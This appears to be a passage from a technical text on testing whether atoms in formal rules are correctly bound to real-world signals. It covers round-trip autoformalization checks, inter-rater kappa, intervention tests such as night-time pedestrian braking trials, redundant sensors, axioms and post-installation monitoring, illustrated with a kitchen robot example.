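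The robot experiments give mixed evidence on whether models share people's concepts. The Skittles filter worked on bags of colours it had never been trained on, which suggests that its image network groups bags roughly as people do. But the maze planner's encoder left out a block that anyone looking at the pictures would have noticed. Mootz and colleagues point out that an encoder trained to predict its own next hidden state can do so well while discarding information that matters for control. The argument from prediction therefore depends on what the model has to predict. Training a model to predict only its own hidden state gives it less pressure to represent a person than training it to reproduce the whole picture. Neither experiment involved a model that understood its surroundings better than its users did, which is the case that worries Christiano and colleagues.

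## Ways to test a binding

An engineer can test a binding by comparing the atom's value with the condition it stands for, whether that value comes from a probe on a hidden state, a motion sensor or a database column. This takes staged scenes, extra equipment or people's time. Checking the formula takes much less work, so engineers may be tempted to do only that.

### Why checking the formula is not enough

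A program can check that a formula is well formed, that some trace satisfies it, and that it is equivalent to an expert's version. Neither these checks nor a proof can show what the atoms are bound to. The example traces from English and colleagues also expose a formula about the wrong chair. But a trace is already a list of atoms, so using one requires assuming that the labelling is right.

Round-trip translation starts from the original sentence and needs no expert's version. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A language model works in three separate steps:

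1. It translates the rule x into a formula y₁.
2. It translates y₁ back into English, giving x′, without access to x.
3. It translates x′ into a second formula y₂.

A solver then searches for a situation in which y₁ and y₂ have different truth values. If there is none, the rule passes. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed at first. For each failure, a model identified the step that had lost the meaning, and the system redid that step and the ones after it, up to three times. This raised the pass rate to between 79% and 95%.

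A pass is only moderate evidence that a formula is faithful. A separate language model compared x with x′ and found them contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. One of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts, and rated 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones as faithful, so most failures in this small sample were false alarms. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that a successful round trip does not always mean that the first translation was correct.

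Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an error common to both formulas passes the check. Wrong bindings are especially likely to appear in both. Suppose the first step translates "long chair" as chair when the right constant is bench. The back-translation mentions a chair, the third step translates that as chair again, and the formulas agree. In the Texas experiments, every prompt contained the same vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates, and the back-translations tended to repeat the predicates' names word for word, which makes it easy to pick the same wrong predicate twice. The check does catch inconsistent choices. For instance, when the vocabulary lacked a predicate, the two formulas often used different substitutes and the rule failed the check.

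Back-translation never reveals that the right symbol has the wrong signal behind it. The kitchen rule becomes G ¬(robot_in_kitchen ∧ person_in_kitchen), then "the robot must never be in the kitchen while a person is there", then the same formula again. No step involves the sensor. Comparing the original rule x with its back-translation x′ doesn't help, because both mention a person. An engineer could improve the check by giving the back-translation step each atom's definition instead of its name. The result would then forbid the robot to be in the kitchen "if the sensor has registered motion in the last 30 seconds", and a householder could object. This works only if the definition matches the signal the atom actually uses.

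The following tests use the world itself, or at least recordings of it.

| Test | What goes in | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition rule | a written rule, a set of recordings, and two people who don't confer | the two people give different answers |
| Intervention | a scene that the tester can change | the atom stays the same when its condition changes, or flips when something else does |
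| Second sensor | the values from two sensors at the same moments | the values differ |
| Axioms | a log of several atoms, and rules that connect them | the log contains an impossible combination |
| Monitoring | live data, and a sample that a person checks | an alarm, or a wrong value in the sample |

### Two people apply the same rule

According to Jackson, someone who has written a designation, the rule for recognising when an atom is true, can no longer answer a critic with "it all depends on what you mean". To test the rule, two people apply it separately to the same cases. Their raw agreement p_o is misleading, since they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

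κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_e is the agreement expected if each person gave the same number of "yes" answers at random. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose the engineer collects 200 clips from the open-plan flat, many of them awkward cases, and asks Anna and Ben whether "a person is in the kitchen" is true in each. Both answer yes for 70 clips and no for 90. Anna alone answers yes for 30, and Ben alone for 10, so they agree on 80%. Anna answers yes half the time and Ben 40% of the time, so p_e is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and κ is 0.6. Most of the disagreements are about someone on a stool at the counter, whom Anna counts as in the kitchen.

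The engineer rewrites the rule as "some part of a living person's body is over the kitchen tiles or in the doorway". On 200 new clips, each answers yes 100 times, and they disagree on eight clips, four in each direction. Agreement is 96% and κ is 0.92.

If the engineer had drawn 200 clips at random from an ordinary week, nearly all would have shown an empty kitchen. Suppose both people answer no for 190 and yes for two, and disagree on eight as before. Agreement is still 96%, but κ is only 0.31, because two people who nearly always answer no agree 94% of the time by chance. Of the ten clips for which at least one of them answered yes, they agree on only two.

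Published results show the same gap between percent agreement and κ. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an automated judge scored the same 57 interactions twice. Its risk-level scores matched 88% of the time, with a weighted κ of 0.16, while its policy-alignment scores matched 84% of the time, with a κ of 0.79. *SpecEval* (2025) had three people judge whether 60 chatbot answers complied with a written specification, and attributes their low κ to most of the answers being compliant. An engineer testing a binding should therefore include enough cases where the proposition is true and enough where it is false.

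Agreement also depends on the rule being judged. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge 5,000 answers against OpenAI's specification for its models. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers, and κ for all three was 0.42. They disagreed mostly because they interpreted the principles differently. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the same three judges classified the same 249 failed submissions. Their κ was 0.55 for "ineffective test assertions" but 0.88 for "unverified post-test modification", which is probably easier to look up. An average over all atoms would hide such differences, so each atom needs its own score.

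This test catches vague terms and unclear boundaries before anyone buys a sensor. It can't catch a wrong signal, because neither person sees the signal. It also misses a misunderstanding that both people share. Two engineers might agree that the stools are outside the kitchen when the householder thinks they are inside, so the householder should be one of the two people in the test.

Once people agree on the labels, those labels can serve as the reference for testing each atom separately. *SkillWrapper* (2025), a system in which a robot invents its own predicates, reports accuracies from 88.3% to 100% for individual predicates. Its plans succeeded less often than one would expect from these accuracies, partly because one wrong truth value can make a plan fail.

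### Changing the world and watching the atom

In an intervention test, the tester changes only the condition that the atom stands for and checks that the atom flips. The tester then holds that condition fixed, changes other things, and checks that the atom doesn't flip. Recordings alone can't replace this test, because in a recording the condition and its usual signs mostly change together.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, ran the second half of this test on three cars from model year 2023. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night. The mannequin was present in all 167 trials, and only its clothing, the lighting and the side it crossed from changed. The table gives each car's average percentage reduction in speed with low beams and the recommended street lighting, as listed in *High-visibility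 clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the announcement from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

| Car | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs and joints | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |
| Subaru Forester | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the mannequin in reflective strips, in any lighting, although such strips help human drivers recognise people. The Honda had earned the second-highest rating in the institute's standard night test, where the mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a test with a single outfit would have missed the problem. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* describes a later test by the motoring organisation AAA, in which cars avoided the pedestrian in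 60% of night-time trials, up from none in 2019. The effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

These tests measure braking, so they can't distinguish a car that failed to detect the mannequin from one that detected it and didn't brake. They also use a standard mannequin, which Kidd and Spivey warn may encourage manufacturers to design systems that recognise it but do worse with real people.

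When the inputs are images, a program can make the changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tests networks that predict named concepts, such as "red fruit", before giving an answer. It changes the image outside the concept's region and measures whether the prediction stays the same. One version of the test replaces the surroundings with other realistic ones, another masks them, and a third searches for the change that disturbs the prediction most. The third is the most demanding because it does not depend on a tester guessing what might go wrong.

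In the flat, the engineer compares two bindings for person_in_kitchen: the motion sensor with its 30-second rule and the camera detector at its low threshold. All the numbers are invented.

| Staged scene | Trials | Correct value | Errors, motion sensor | Errors, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben walks in | 300 | true | 0 | 0 |
| Ben sits still for five minutes | 40 | true | 38 | 0 |
| Ben crouches behind the counter for a minute | 40 | true | 12 | 31 |
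| nobody there; lighting, curtains and chairs change | 100 | false | 3 | 2 |
| nobody there except the mannequin | 20 | false | 0 | 20 |
| a neighbour on the balcony, behind glass | 20 | false | 0 | 14 |

The first row gives a statistical bound on the sensor's miss rate. If the real miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is below 5% for any p above about 1%, so the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the sensor misses at most 1% of entries. More generally, n trials without a miss give a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% would need about 3,000 trials. A single miss in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

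The bound covers only walking in, and the same sensor failed almost every time Ben sat still. It also assumes that the trials resemble later entries. If Ben made all 300 in one afternoon, in the same clothes, they are close to one trial repeated 300 times. A car that stops for a mannequin in black could pass 300 such trials and still hit a mannequin wearing reflective strips. The bound also doesn't limit false alarms or the total number of misses. With ten entries a day, a 1% miss rate means one miss every ten days on average.

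The most direct test for an atom bound to a proxy, or to a command instead of its effect, is intervention, which means changing the condition and checking whether the atom's value follows. At Three Mile Island, jamming the valve open and then sending the signal to close it would have shown that the light did not track the valve's position. The test misses errors that appear only under conditions nobody stages, and errors in the tester's own idea of the correct value. Some conditions are too dangerous to stage outside a simulator, and the simulator's own bindings may be wrong.

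### A second sensor that fails differently

Comparing two sensors can test a binding without staged scenes or labels. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes a rule that flags every moment when the vehicles detected by a camera don't match those detected by a laser scanner. When people checked 50 flagged moments, 98% contained a real error.

Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal the errors they make at the same time. Suppose the engineer adds a heat camera to the kitchen and stages 1,000 one-minute periods with Ben there. The ordinary camera misses him in 40 and the heat camera in 50. If the errors were independent, both would miss him in about two periods, but both miss him in 14 because they are on the same wall and the counter blocks both views. A comparison reveals the 62 periods in which only one camera is wrong, but not these 14. Moving the heat camera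 to the ceiling would probably help more than buying a better one.

A second language model is often a poor substitute for a second sensor, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Vision-language models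 that judge the same kitchen picture may well have similar blind spots, and they also rely on the same input.

The system must also combine the sensors' readings correctly. Two of the three cars in the crosswalk tests had both radar and cameras, so at least one of the two that did not respond to a pedestrian in reflective strips had radar. It is unclear why the radar did not help, but software that brakes only when both sensors detect a pedestrian would not brake for one whom either sensor missed. For the kitchen rule, person_in_kitchen should be true if either sensor detects someone. People also have to act when sensors disagree, and at Three Mile Island nobody acted on the hot pipe.

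A second sensor is good at exposing proxies, blocked views and out-of-date values, as long as the two sensors fail under different conditions. It can't expose an error in the definition. If the engineer wrongly set the edge of the kitchen at x = 3 for both sensors, they will give the same result for Ben on his stool.

### Axioms between atoms

Some combinations of atoms are impossible whatever the sensor readings. For *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules that exclude such combinations among 41 labels used in driving videos, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". They tested six detectors, and more than 90% of each detector's predictions broke at least one rule.

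However, a labelling can obey the rules and still be wrong. The rules allow almost five million of the roughly 2.2 trillion combinations of the 41 labels. The best model in the study was one that Giunchiglia and colleagues had trained with the rules and forced to obey them. It scored 31.8 out of 100 for detection, compared with 30.8 for the same model without the rules.

One method of finding out what a language model knows looks for a feature inside the model that is as consistent as knowledge would be, for example by giving a statement and its negation opposite values. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can meet this condition. In their experiments, the method often found some other prominent feature instead of knowledge.

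Axioms can test reference labels too. Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because mistakes in the human labels violated it. An engineer building a monitor might prefer to keep the rule and correct the labels.

Suppose the engineer checks two weeks of logs from the flat where Ben lives alone with a motion sensor in every room. The axiom that he is in at most one room fails 210 times, but as before, only when he walks between rooms. The axiom that he is in at least one room while he is at home fails for about nine hours a day, mostly when he is asleep or reading, and so exposes the more dangerous error.

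A violation shows that some atom is wrong, but not which one. The fault could also be in ben_at_home, which depends on a contact on the front door. If Anna comes to stay, both axioms need rewriting, and "someone is in at least one room" will hold whenever she moves about, even if Ben is sitting still in the kitchen. As with Putnam's swap, the axioms still hold if the cables for the kitchen and bedroom sensors are exchanged, unless another atom distinguishes the two rooms. A rule that only the kitchen contains a stove would distinguish them if the stove sent a signal when someone turned it on by hand.

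### Monitoring after installation

The earlier tests all use conditions that somebody chose, and the flat can change afterwards, so monitoring applies the axioms and sensor comparisons to live data. *Model Assertions* also includes rules about time, such as one that flags a car that disappears from a video and soon reappears. For each rule, people checked 50 flagged outputs, and between 88% and 100% were real model errors. Even 50 out of 50 is consistent with a false-alarm share of up to about 6%, by the same calculation as for the staged entries. Some errors had higher confidence scores than 94% of all detections, so a monitor that looked only for low confidence would have missed them. On one traffic camera, labelling flagged frames first achieved a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than labelling random frames.

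The 88% to 100% is the share of alarms that were real errors. It does not measure how many errors raised no alarm. Estimating that number requires checking moments when the system reported nothing unusual.

Suppose that, with Ben's consent, the robot's camera saves a short clip whenever the robot enters the kitchen, and a person checks 20 randomly chosen clips each week. After ten weeks, none of the 200 clips checked shows anyone in the kitchen. By the 3/n rule, the kitchen is occupied in at most about 1.5% of the robot's entries. Unlike the bound from the staged trials, this one is based on ordinary life, including evenings and visitors. But it bounds the share of the robot's entries that were wrong, while the staged trials bound the share of Ben's entries that the sensor missed.

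Then Ben buys an armchair for the kitchen. In the next four weeks, three of the 80 clips show him sitting in it. That is nearly 4%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 1% to 11%. In those weeks, the monitor for the formula raises only one alarm, when Ben stands up while the robot is beside him. The engineer also has to look at each period separately, because the rate over all 14 weeks is three in 280 clips, or about 1%, which looks no worse than before.

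Only monitoring can catch a binding that was right when the engineer installed it and has since become wrong. It finds the error only after the robot has gone in, so it suits rules where one violation is tolerable. It also misses whatever the reviewer can't see in the clip, such as someone crouching behind the counter. Replacing the motion sensor with the camera creates a new binding, and the 300 staged entries and the 200 clips are not evidence about it.
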